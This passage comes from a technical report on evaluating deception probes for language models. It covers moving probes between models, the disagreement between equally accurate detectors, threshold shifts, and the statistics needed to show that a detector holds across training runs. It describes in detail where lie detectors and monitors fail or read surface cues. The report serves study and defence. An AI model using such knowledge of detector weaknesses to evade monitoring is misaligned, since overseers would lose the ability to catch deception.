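Armstrong and colleagues explain the pattern with a coverage score. Let $\delta_S$ be the source's direction, calculated as a difference between mean activations. With $G$ as in the ridge formula, the score is the share of the direction's length that survives the regression's shrinkage:

$$c = \frac{\lVert \delta_S\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1} G \rVert}{\lVert \delta_S \rVert}$$

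To see what this does, split $\delta_S$ into components $a_i$ along the principal directions of the map's training data, and let $s_i$ be the amount of variation in each direction. Then

$$c^2 = \frac{\sum_i a_i^2 \left(\frac{s_i}{s_i + \lambda}\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the map keeps 99% of a component where $s_i$ is 99 but only 20% where $s_i$ is 0.25. A tool split equally between these two directions has a coverage of 0.71. If the prompts never vary along the tool's direction, the coverage is 0 and the map erases the tool.

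The team proved a bound for the case where the two models' activations really are related by a linear map $A$ plus random noise. The angle $\theta$ between the expected carried tool and the target's own then satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1 - c^2}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\lVert A \rVert\,\lVert \delta_S \rVert}{\lVert \delta_S A \rVert} \ge 1$$

The factor $\kappa$ is large if $A$ shrinks the tool's direction much more than other directions. In the best case, $\kappa = 1$ and the cosine is at least the coverage $c$. Average coverage on TruthfulQA was 0.64 with the ordinary questions and 0.93 with the task prompts. If the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.95, the cosine formula would then guarantee an AUROC of at least 0.85 with the ordinary questions and 0.94 with the task prompts. If $\kappa$ were 2, the guarantee would fall to 0.87 with the task prompts, and there would be none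 with the ordinary questions.

Across more than 16,000 combinations of models, maps and random draws, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was 0.68 for TruthfulQA, 0.71 for ARC, 0.67 for refusal and 0.45 for sentiment. But coverage mostly separates good maps from bad ones. Among refusal pairs that all used the ordinary questions, the correlation was −0.05. A developer can use coverage to check whether the prompts were suitable, but not whether two particular models correspond.

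Carrying a direction over from another model also isn't always worthwhile. With labels for just ten TruthfulQA questions, a direction built in the target model recovered 96%, while one carried over using the same ten questions without labels recovered 91%. Carrying a direction over is most useful when the target has no labels at all, which is usually the case for deception.

### Does this extend to deception?

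Transferring a deception probe raises a problem that transferring a correctness direction does not. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiment, every model reads the same candidate answers, and a wrong answer is wrong for all of them. But one model may lie on a prompt where another doesn't. The regression would then pair deceptive activations in the source with honest ones in the target, and would map the source's deception direction to whatever else distinguishes those prompts.

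The coverage score wouldn't reveal this, because apart from the choice of $\lambda$ it depends only on the source model. It could be close to 1 even if the target never lied on any of the prompts. Suitable prompts are also harder to collect. Someone can gather exam answers without knowing which are right, but to gather text on which an unfamiliar model lies, they need some idea of when it lies.

A probe carried to another model also keeps the original's ambiguities. Fifty ordinary questions with correct answers can't distinguish the truth from the answer that the situation calls for, and neither can the ally trials in Jayabahu's game. A perfect map would reproduce this ambiguity in every target model, and agreement between the models would then look like confirmation.

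Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tested this directly with lies. Nyoma described each activation in every model by its cosine similarity to that model's activations on the same 48 neutral prompts. A rotation doesn't change these similarities, so a probe trained on them can move between models without fitting a map between them. Nyoma trained probes on 24 facts that a model either stated truthfully or got wrong on instruction, and moved them between Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. The six transfers had a mean AUROC of 0.933. When the instructions for lying also changed, from a fiction game to a bluffing game, the mean was 0.821.

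The prompts that asked for a lie were longer, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length. Probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, scoring 0.87 to 0.90. Transfers involving Phi-3 dropped sharply or reversed, and the score from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Phi-3 reacted unusually strongly to the padding, so the cause could be the padding itself or an earlier reliance on prompt length. The probes may also detect the instruction to lie rather than the lying. Transfer of a deception probe is therefore plausible between Qwen and SmolLM2, but the evidence is much weaker than for correctness.

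### Do different families tell us about different seeds?

Two seeds of one model share their architecture, vocabulary and training text, while Llama and Qwen share much less. If a correctness direction can move between families, it should move between seeds at least as easily. Armstrong and colleagues' results partly support this. When the map included task prompts, TruthfulQA recovery was 99% within families and 98% across them. On ARC, when the map included only the ordinary questions, recovery was 45% within families and 11% across them, although the intervals were wide. Closely related models may therefore need less coverage of the task in the map.

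However, models in the same family differ in size and post-training as well as starting weights, so none of the 110 pairs isolates the effect of the seed. The five seeds in the experiment changed the prompts and controls but not the models. All 11 models are also finished products that their developers chose to release. Such a collection would probably exclude unlucky runs like the two outliers in *PolyPythias*, on which a carried probe would be most likely to fail.

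High recovery also doesn't measure how much two models differ. Recovery is relative to the target's own direction, so if that direction works poorly on one run, a carried direction can recover 100% and work just as poorly. A map that fits well on familiar answers also may not preserve differences that appear on unfamiliar ones, where BERT models from different seeds diverged most.

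## Do detectors with equal scores flag the same cases?

Two detectors with the same error rate can make their errors on different transcripts. If a developer retrains a model, refits its probe and gets the same overall score as before, the new probe may still pass some transcripts that the old one flagged and flag others that the old one passed. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity and have mostly studied it in classifiers that predict outcomes such as rearrest or income. No study seems to have measured it for deception probes from different training runs, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector that gives yes/no verdicts.

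### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, start from a baseline classifier $h_0$ with error rate $R(h_0)$. They then consider every classifier of the same type whose error rate is at most $\epsilon$ higher:

$$S_\epsilon = \{h : R(h) \le R(h_0) + \epsilon\}$$

Later papers call this the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Marx and colleagues measure conflict within the set in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one competitor disagrees with the baseline:

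$$\alpha_\epsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{h \in S_\epsilon} \mathbf{1}\left[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)\right]$$

Discrepancy is the largest share of verdicts that could change if the developer replaced the baseline with a single competitor:

$$\delta_\epsilon = \max_{h \in S_\epsilon} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)\right]$$

Ambiguity is never smaller than discrepancy, and it can be larger because different competitors can change different verdicts. In one of the paper's examples, four classifiers each get a different 25 of 100 cases wrong. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, so the discrepancy is 50%. But on every case, one classifier disagrees with the other three, so the ambiguity is 100%.

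The error rate limits the discrepancy. Two yes/no classifiers can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so

$$\delta_\epsilon \le R(h_0) + R(h) \le 2R(h_0) + \epsilon$$

On a dataset of rearrests from the COMPAS study, the best linear classifier had an error rate of about 33%. Marx and colleagues compared it with classifiers whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher. Switching to any one of these changed at most 17% of predictions (the discrepancy), far below the limit of 66%. But for 44% of people, at least one of them gave a different prediction from the best classifier (the ambiguity).

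Discrepancy describes the worst replacement, but a developer who retrains usually gets a more typical one, so pairwise disagreement is more informative for them. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) describes pairwise disagreement as the probability that two models from the set give different decisions. Its average over all cases equals one minus the average verdict agreement.

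### An example with 1,000 transcripts

Suppose two detectors each misclassify 50 of 1,000 transcripts. If they share $k$ of these errors, they disagree on $100 - 2k$ transcripts. They can therefore disagree on as few as 0 or as many as 100 transcripts, although both are 95% accurate.

With ten such detectors, the conflicts add up. If each has an independent 5% chance of error on every transcript, the share on which at least two of them disagree is

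$$1 - 0.95^{10} - 0.05^{10} \approx 0.40$$

The table compares this with other patterns of error. In the second row, all ten detectors get the same 30 transcripts wrong, and each also gets 20 of the others wrong at random.

| Errors of each detector | Transcripts on which two detectors disagree | Transcripts on which any of the ten disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 shared | 0 | 0 |
| 30 shared, 20 independent | 39 | 182 |
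| All 50 independent | 95 | 401 |
| None shared | 100 | 500 |

The figure of 401 is a reference point, not a forecast, because real classifiers tend to misclassify the same cases. The 100 fine-tunes of BERT described earlier had an error rate of about 16% on ordinary test data. If their errors had been independent, two runs would have disagreed on at least 27% of examples, but on average they disagreed on 6.9%. Deception probes that share a training set and a base model probably also share many errors, though nobody knows what proportion.

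When lies are rare, two detectors can also agree on most transcripts while disagreeing about many of the lies. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 transcripts are deceptive, and each detector catches 10 of them without any false alarms. If they catch different lies, they agree on 98% of the transcripts but disagree about every lie. Cohen's kappa is about −0.01, meaning their agreement is no better than chance.

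Conflicting predictions can also be more common in one demographic group than another. In a dataset of violent rearrests, Marx and colleagues found them for 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants. Deception detectors might similarly conflict more often on one kind of lie.

### How serious is each conflict?

Ambiguity counts a transcript in the same way whether one detector in ten dissents or the ten split evenly. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a conflict ratio that separates these cases. If $n_1$ detectors flag a transcript and $n_0$ do not, the ratio is

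$$c(x) = \frac{\min(n_1, n_0)}{n_1 + n_0}$$

The conflict ratio runs from 0, when all detectors agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. The $\delta$-ambiguity is the share of cases whose conflict ratio exceeds a chosen level $\delta$ (not the discrepancy above). In the example with independent errors, 315 of the 401 disputed transcripts have a single dissenting detector. Only about 12 have a ratio above 0.2, so raising $\delta$ from 0 to 0.2 reduces the ambiguity from 40% to about 1%.

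Verdicts can also exaggerate a conflict between nearly equal scores. If one detector gives a transcript a 49% probability of deception and another gives it 51%, a threshold of 50% produces opposite verdicts. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, therefore measure the spread of the probabilities themselves:

$$m(x) = 2^{C(x)}, \qquad C(x) = \sup_{P}\,\inf_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(h(x)\,\Vert\, q\right)$$

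Here $h(x)$ is the pair of probabilities that model $h$ gives to "deceptive" and "honest", and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in bits. For any weighting $P$ of the models, $q$ is the single prediction with the smallest average divergence from theirs. The formula uses the weighting that makes this average largest. For a yes/no detector, the capacity runs from 1, when all models give the same probability, to 2, when one model is certain of deception and another is certain of honesty.

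| Probabilities of deception from two detectors | Capacity of the probabilities | Capacity of the verdicts at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 1.0002 | 2 |
| 0.40 and 0.55 | 1.01 | 2 |
| 0.15 and 0.90 | 1.37 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

The third row shows a severe conflict, but its capacity is closer to 1 than to 2. Hsu and Calmon acknowledge that the measure can be small even when the scores differ a lot, and they recommend reporting both scores and verdicts. A developer acts on the verdict, so a near-tie matters if it determines whether anyone reviews a transcript.

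### When all the scores shift

Some disagreement comes only from the threshold. Suppose a test set has 900 honest and 100 deceptive transcripts. On the first training run, the scores follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for honest transcripts and 3 for deceptive ones. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%. On later runs, the detector ranks every transcript in the same order, but all its scores are half a point lower or higher.

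| Shift in scores | AUROC | False positive rate | False alarms | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.983 | 0.2% | 2 | 57 |
| None | 0.983 | 1.0% | 9 | 75 |
| +0.5 | 0.983 | 3.4% | 31 | 88 |

The AUROC is identical, but the upward shift more than triples the false alarms. The first and last runs in the table disagree on about 60 transcripts. Resetting each threshold to give a 1% false positive rate would remove all of these disagreements. When two detectors still disagree after such a reset, it is because they rank the transcripts differently.

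*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from detectors that check whether text breaks a written rule. Qwen3Guard, a model fine-tuned to flag unsafe text, had an AUROC of 0.908, and a general-purpose judge model had 0.901. At their original thresholds, their F1 scores, which combine the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct, were 0.158 and 0.831 respectively. Resetting the thresholds with ten labelled pairs changed the F1 scores to 0.804 and 0.817. These are two different models used outside their usual settings, so retraining with a new seed would probably cause a much smaller shift.

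*Beyond AUROC* (2026) separates the two effects for detectors of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These detectors depend on a set of reference examples. The study draws new reference sets, resets the threshold each time, and compares the catch rate for each family of attacks. It also measures the false positive rate on a second set of harmless prompts to check whether the threshold still gives the intended rate.

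### The same transcript or the same prompt?

In the original definition of predictive multiplicity, every classifier receives the same input. Two probes that read one model's activations on the same transcript meet this condition. Two retrained language models with their own probes also meet it if both models are given the same stored text, because each detector is then a model and its probe together, with the text as input.

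The definition no longer applies if each model writes its own response to the same prompt. Suppose two models each lie on 100 of 1,000 prompts, with only 60 of them in common. Perfect detectors for the two models would then disagree on 80 prompts. Even the same model can write different text after a change in rounding, as in the sentiment and spam experiment.

A developer may still want to know how often the verdict changes when a new model answers the same prompt, but that rate reflects changes in the model's behaviour as well as changes in the detector. Scoring stored text, as suggested earlier, removes the changes in behaviour.

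### Retraining finds only some of the conflicts

Researchers can't list every neural network with a nearly optimal score, so they usually train a limited number of models and measure how much their predictions differ. This can miss many conflicts. When Marx and colleagues compared 1,100 linear classifiers that differed only in their penalties on large weights, they found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7% on the COMPAS data, whereas an exact search of all linear classifiers within the tolerance found 44% and 17%.

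Varying the training data can reveal conflict between models that varying the seed misses. Frohnapfel and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which half of the cases were equally likely to have either label. They greatly underestimated the conflict when they trained 10,000 decision trees on the same sample, varying the seed and other settings. They came much closer to the true level with only 200 trees, each trained on a different random resample of the data. On COMPAS data, 500 trees trained on resamples had an ambiguity of 48%, compared with 52% for an exhaustive set of over two million trees.

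This matters for linear probes, since a new seed alone doesn't change a logistic regression. Ten refits with different seeds would agree on every transcript, but that wouldn't show whether other probes that fit the data equally well flag the same ones. Refitting on resampled contrasting pairs of honest and dishonest text would find some of those other probes. It wouldn't show what happens when the language model itself changes.

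How much similarly accurate models disagree can depend more on the source of randomness in training than on the number of models. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained sets of 100 small neural networks on images and tabular data, varying only the initial weights, the order of the data, or the units that training temporarily switches off. On the tabular data, varying the initial weights usually left the fewest models within a given distance of the best accuracy, but these models often disagreed on more cases than the larger sets did. Adding models to a set cannot reduce the number of cases on which they disagree, so the greater disagreement in the smaller sets must come from differences between the models. The number of retrained detectors that pass a validation test is therefore a poor guide to whether they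 agree.

### Proposals for regulation and auditing

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that conflict ratios could help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. For high-risk systems, Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Articles 11 and 13 require documentation that covers performance for specific persons, though Article 13 requires this only "when appropriate". The researchers suggest that providers keep a small set of alternative models with similar accuracy, so that users can check how far the models agree about a particular person. A human would then help decide cases with a high conflict ratio.

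This is a legal interpretation, not an established requirement. The Act doesn't mention conflict ratios or say how to choose the individuals, and Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that their advice to users goes beyond current obligations. Their argument also concerns decisions about people, such as job applications, so it doesn't directly cover a probe that monitors a language model's transcripts, although the calculation would work for one.

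Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, use several models to decide which predictions a human should review. For a case $x$, let $\bar f(x)$ be the average of the probabilities $f_k(x)$ from $M$ models, and let $v_1, \dots, v_S$ be copies of the case with a little random noise added. The consistency score is

$$c(x) = \left|\bar f(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \frac{1}{MS}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\left|f_k(x) - f_k(v_j)\right|$$

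The score is high if the average is far from the decision threshold and the individual predictions barely change when the input changes. Cases with low scores go to a human.

The team tested this on 100 fine-tunes of BERT that judged whether two sentences were paraphrases. With a single model, about 40% of the wrong predictions escaped review. This fell to about 25% with three models and about 15% with all 100, and averaging ten models was enough to get most of the gain. Averaging also sent more correct predictions to review. Banerjee and colleagues warn that models can agree with each other and all be wrong.

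Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, instead change the models' predictions until they agree. For two models that disagree strongly, their method finds the labelled validation cases on which they differ in the same direction. It then shifts the less accurate model's predictions on those cases towards the labels and the average prediction of all the models, and keeps the change only if the error falls. It applies the same shift to test cases with the same pattern of disagreement.

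On four datasets, this method reduced the rate of disagreement by 91% to nearly 100%, while accuracy changed by −0.7% to +2.6%. But it doesn't correct any bias that all the models share, because a shared bias causes no disagreement. It also needs reliable labels for the disputed cases, which are hard to get for strategic deception.

### Does averaging several probes help?

Averaging reduces errors that differ between probes. Suppose the random error in each probe's score has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two probes have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the error in the average of $m$ probes is

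$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{m}\right)$$

Averaging ten probes with independent errors reduces the variance to 10% of its original value. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls only to 64%, and adding more probes cannot bring it below 60%.

Majority voting has the same limit. In the example with 1,000 transcripts and ten detectors, the vote would almost never be wrong if the errors were independent. If all ten detectors shared 30 of their 50 errors, the vote would still get those 30 wrong, and if they shared all 50, voting would have no benefit.

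Linear probes have another limitation. If they read the same activations, the average of their scores is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(w_k \cdot h + b_k) = \bar w \cdot h + \bar b$$

which is just another linear probe. It costs no more to run than a single probe, but it can't detect anything that a single linear probe couldn't. It may also be worse than one of its members. In the earlier example with two features, the probes at 30 and 60 degrees from the truth axis had test AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.15. Their average points at 45 degrees and has an AUROC of 0.50.

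Deception probes built from the same instructions could easily make the same mistakes. For example, probes refitted on resamples of Apollo's default pairs would probably all wrongly flag the same harmless fiction. Natarajan and colleagues recommend matching the probe to the kind of deception instead of looking for one universal detector. Their tests on synthetic data suggest that this works if the kind is known in advance, but a developer monitoring a new model may not know it.

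Averaging detectors refit on one language model takes the least compute, because they can share its activations, but it also helps least, because they share any flaw in how that model represents deception. To average over training runs, a developer would have to run several language models on every transcript, and all but one of them would only be reading another model's text.

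## What would an evaluation need to show that a detector holds across runs?

Tests of a deception detector usually score many transcripts from one trained model. To show that the result would hold after retraining, an evaluation also has to sample multiple training runs and count each run as one data point, however many transcripts come from it. None of the detector studies described so far does all of this, but several do parts of it, and the statistics are mostly standard.

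### Which runs does the claim cover?

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish an artifact, which is one trained model, from the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, training data, weight initialization method and loss function. A test on one model supports a claim about the artifact. To let researchers make claims about the procedure, the team pretrained BERT 25 times and released every copy.

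A detector's evaluation should state which part of the procedure it repeats. A claim that the detector works on a new fine-tune of the same base model on the same data is narrow, and a developer can test it. A claim about any fine-tune of that base model also covers new data and settings, and a claim about any model trained the same way also covers new pretraining. Varying only the seed is enough to support a claim about seeds, as Bethard accepts, but not a claim about a wider family of models. Of the 85 language-processing papers Bethard reviewed, 24 relied on a single fixed seed and another 24 compared methods by varying only the seed.

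The evaluation also needs to define when a run fails, for example when the probe catches fewer than 80% of lies at a 1% false positive rate. A minimum AUROC is a weaker criterion. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of the falsified cases at a 2% false positive rate and 18.9% at 1%.

### Fix the choices before seeing the test runs

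The developer should choose the layer, the training data and the threshold rule on a set of development runs, then apply them to test runs that were not used to make those choices. Cooney and colleagues separated examples in a similar way, tuning their detectors on about 3,000 samples built from 20 system prompts and testing them on about 5,000 samples with 128 other prompts and different questions.

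Layer choice shows why it matters whether a detector's settings are fixed before or after seeing the results. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) had four models role-play honest and deceptive characters and used the difference in activations as a lie detector. They chose each model's middle layer in advance. At that layer, the detector failed on Qwen2.5-72B, with an average AUROC of 0.453 across datasets. It reached 0.852 at a much later layer, which the team found only by looking through the results and therefore labelled "post hoc". Reporting only the second figure would have hidden the failure of the original procedure.

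A developer can use a fixed layer number or pick the best layer for each run, since the signal can move between layers from one pretraining seed to another. Picking a layer for each run is fair if the selection rule is the same for every run and uses only validation examples.

A developer should also decide beforehand whether to keep the old threshold or reset it on each new run's ordinary chat. A standard probe that Al Zami and colleagues tested on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.936 on one set of lies, yet it flagged none of the 139 lies at a threshold set on Alpaca chat. Lowering the threshold until the probe flagged those lies would have meant tuning the detector on the test data.

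Writing down the tests in advance also makes it harder to drop the unfavourable ones. Al Zami and colleagues added ten roles to a published set, which raised the mean AUROC on Llama by 0.101. One of their pre-registered tests compared this gain with the effect of adding random roles to random sets. The random additions produced gains that large often enough ($p = 0.165$) that luck could explain the improvement, and they reported the test as failed.

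### Hold out whole runs as well as examples

An evaluation can reuse or replace the runs and the examples independently, which gives four kinds of score.

| | Examples from development | New examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs from development** | Shows how well the recipe fits | Tests new text |
| **New runs** | Tests retraining on familiar text | Tests retraining and new text together |

Only the last cell resembles the use of a detector on a newly trained model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, held out whole models in a study of how auditors can estimate a classifier's unfairness. They trained 1,650 small classifiers and used 1,155 of them to train the auditing network, so the test classifiers were new to it. Their lie-detection study used only four large language models, which is closer to the situation of anyone testing deception probes.

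Related items belong on the same side of the split. Zolfaghari kept the correct and incorrect answers to each question together, which lowered the AUROC by less than 0.007 for most models but by 0.019 for Qwen2.5-7B. Two checkpoints of one run should also stay together, as should two fine-tunes of one base model if the claim is about pretraining.

### Report refitted and frozen probes

For runs that share a base model, the evaluation should report both scores for every test run, because each combination of scores has a different likely explanation.

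| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The signal is still there, in much the same direction |
| Fails | Works | The signal is still there, but its direction changed |
| Works | Fails | The new fit picked up a different property |
| Fails | Fails | The signal weakened, or the labels are wrong |

Al Zami and colleagues built their main detector twice, once on the original Llama model and once on a version fine-tuned to hide its knowledge of the user's gender. The first detector had an AUROC of 0.802 and the second had 0.841. This small difference changed the conclusion because the central 95% of random directions reached as high as 0.824 on the same transcripts, so only the second detector beat chance by their criterion.

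*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) used a lie detector to help train Llama models. The detector continued to use the original model's activations after training had changed the model. The researchers then refitted the probe on the trained models' own activations, with three seeds at each of two model sizes. They concluded that using the original model's activations hadn't distorted their estimates of how much deception went undetected.

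For new pretraining seeds, only the refitted score is informative, since an unchanged probe should fail anyway.

### Check what else the detector could be reading

Stability across runs counts in a probe's favour only if the probe also beats a text-only baseline. If every run scores the same stored transcripts, as earlier sections recommended, a detector that used only the words would give identical verdicts on every run, so its seed variance would be zero and its verdict agreement 100%.

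Al Zami and colleagues found a strong baseline of this kind in a dataset where models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can in fact answer. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916 on Llama. They therefore retested their detectors on 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consisted of the same sentence. Their three main role-play detectors scored between 0.712 and 0.721, within the range of random directions, whose upper end was 0.733. A direction based on whether the model knows the answer scored 0.793. Even this result should be read with care, because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions.

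Goyal and colleagues trained detectors on the reply alone, then added word probabilities, and then hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. The largest improvement on familiar lies came from adding that first hidden layer, but more access didn't always help with unfamiliar types of lie. An evaluation across runs could likewise report how much the probe improves on the reply-only detector for each run.

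Evaluations on fine-tunes also need to control for the traces that any fine-tuning leaves. One option is to run the detector on the original model as it processes the fine-tuned model's transcripts. If the detector works equally well there, it is probably responding to the text. For the Llama fine-tune that hides the user's gender, Al Zami and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.861 inside the fine-tune and 0.629 in the original model, which suggests that the fine-tuned model's internal state mattered. But in the same test on a similar fine-tune of Mistral, the detector scored 0.440. The other option is Zolfaghari's control, a pair of fine-tunes on unrelated data, which an evaluation would have to repeat for every seed.

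### Report every run, and the worst one

An average across seeds can describe a model that none of the runs produced. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) examines whether image models can be interpreted patch by patch. In one configuration, one seed produced an interpretable model, a second produced a model with inverted explanations, and a third produced a model with no usable explanation.

An evaluation should report a detector's worst result separately. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares lie detectors on three language models, using text the models wrote themselves and text the researchers supplied. One probe that was stable on Llama fell to an AUROC of 0.215 on supplied text in Gemma 4. Another scored 0.982 on Gemma 3's own text and 0.201 on supplied text. The study's own probe never fell below 0.900, and that minimum is more useful to a cautious developer than an average.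 The study compares different models rather than different seeds, but reporting the minimum would also work for seeds.

A method that works very well on average can still do much worse in some cases. Armstrong and colleagues transferred refusal directions between models using one of their better maps. On average, the transferred directions did about as well as the target models' own, but the worst of 500 transfers recovered only 44% of the effect. The worst result also tends to get worse as the number of runs grows, so it means little unless the number of runs is reported too. For normally distributed scores, the lowest of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 25 is almost two below.

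The last item to report is verdict agreement at the chosen threshold. Because rare lies can make overall agreement misleadingly high, the evaluation should also compare the flagged sets $A$ and $B$ directly. The Jaccard index does this:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two probes each flag 20 transcripts and share 15, their Jaccard index is 15/25, or 0.6. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends the same index for comparing circuits, the sets of model components thought to produce a behaviour. It tentatively suggests a minimum average of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples of the data. Nobody has proposed a minimum for deception verdicts, and 0.8 would be a strict threshold for them.

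### More examples cannot replace more runs

Suppose an evaluation tests $k$ runs on the same $n$ examples and averages the scores. Let $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$ be the variance in true performance between runs, and let $\sigma_{\text{ex}}^2$ be the variance between examples. The standard error of the average is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ex}}^2}{n}}$$

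More examples reduce the second term but not the first. A third term, for examples that are hard only for some runs, shrinks as $k \times n$ grows and is usually small.

Suppose a detector has about 90% accuracy, so $\sigma_{\text{ex}}$ is 0.3, and its true accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02.

| Runs | SE with 1,000 examples | SE with 10,000 examples | SE with 100,000 examples |
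|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

Ten runs with 1,000 examples each give a slightly more precise average than three runs with 100,000. The first row is optimistic in practice, because a researcher with one run can't estimate $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ and will probably report only the second term.

*Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) gives an example from a comparison of methods for predicting where people look. In one condition, the 95% interval was about ±0.10° when the researchers resampled images and about ±0.58° when they accounted for training seeds. In another condition, resampling images after three seeds suggested a real difference between two methods. That difference disappeared when the researchers added two more seeds, whereas adding more images would only have made the false result look more certain.

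Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated how variation between seeds affects model comparisons in medical imaging. When the standard deviation between seeds was one percentage point, a one-point difference between two single models was likely to produce a false claim of superiority, whatever the size of the test set. Confident claims needed a difference of more than three points. They estimated seed variation from test sets of at most a few hundred images, and warn that the variation may be smaller on larger test sets.

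The right unit to resample isn't always obvious. Armstrong and colleagues had 110 pairs drawn from only 11 models, so each model appeared in 20 pairs. When they resampled models instead of pairs, their intervals became two to three times wider, and they used the wider ones throughout.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

The formula assumes that the researcher knows both variances. Sellam and colleagues devised a method, the Multi-Bootstrap, that estimates the combined uncertainty directly from the results. Put the scores in a grid with one row per run and one column per example. Then

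1. draw $k$ rows at random with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all;
2. draw $n$ columns in the same way;
3. calculate the average score over the chosen rows and columns;
4. repeat this, say, 1,000 times and use the spread of the averages as the uncertainty.

Sellam and colleagues proved that this works for measures that average over examples, such as accuracy, given enough runs and examples. They expect it to work for AUROC too, with step 3 calculating an AUROC for each chosen run and averaging the results.

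They tested it on gender bias. One set of 25 BERT models received extra training on text with swapped pronouns, and another 25 trained on such text from the start. The second set appeared less biased, by 0.064 on a correlation scale. The verdict on this difference depended on what they resampled:

| Resampled | $p$-value |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 0.005 |
| Examples only | 0.053 |
| Runs and examples | 0.132 |

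Resampling only the runs would have made the improvement look clear, but the examples were the larger source of uncertainty because the test covered just 60 occupations. An evaluation needs to account for both sources rather than assume that one dominates.

The method has a paired version for comparing two treatments of the same run, such as frozen and refitted probes. Each draw uses the same runs and examples for both treatments. Pairing helped Sellam and colleagues show that the extra training reduced bias relative to the original models ($p = 0.001$), although bias ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across the original seeds and that range overlapped with the range after training.

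With only three runs, the Multi-Bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow. One draw in nine consists of the same run three times, and the spread of the resampled averages understates the standard error due to runs by about 18%. A 95% $t$-interval on the three run averages is safer but wide, because its multiplier is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Some developers will care less about the average than about how often a run fails. If a share $p$ of all runs would fail, the chance that $k$ independent runs all pass is $(1-p)^k$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

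$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

| Runs tested, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |

A detector that passes on all three runs tested could still fail on most runs. With ten runs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 26% if none fail and 39% if one does. This calculation requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but it discards a lot of information because a run that barely passes counts the same as a perfect one.

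### Predicting the next run

A prediction interval uses the scores themselves. For $k$ runs with mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the range that should contain the next run's score 95% of the time is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{k-1}\, s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{k}}$$

The 1 under the root is the new run's own variation, $1/k$ is the uncertainty in the mean, and the multiplier $t_{k-1}$ allows for a poorly known $s$. Zolfaghari's three fine-tunes of Gemma-2-2B had a mean AUROC of 0.9961 on exam questions and a standard deviation of 0.0022, so the half-width is

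$$4.303 \times 0.0022 \times \sqrt{4/3} \approx 0.011$$

and the interval runs from about 0.985 to the ceiling of 1. It is five standard deviations wide on each side. With ten runs and the same $s$, it would be 2.4.

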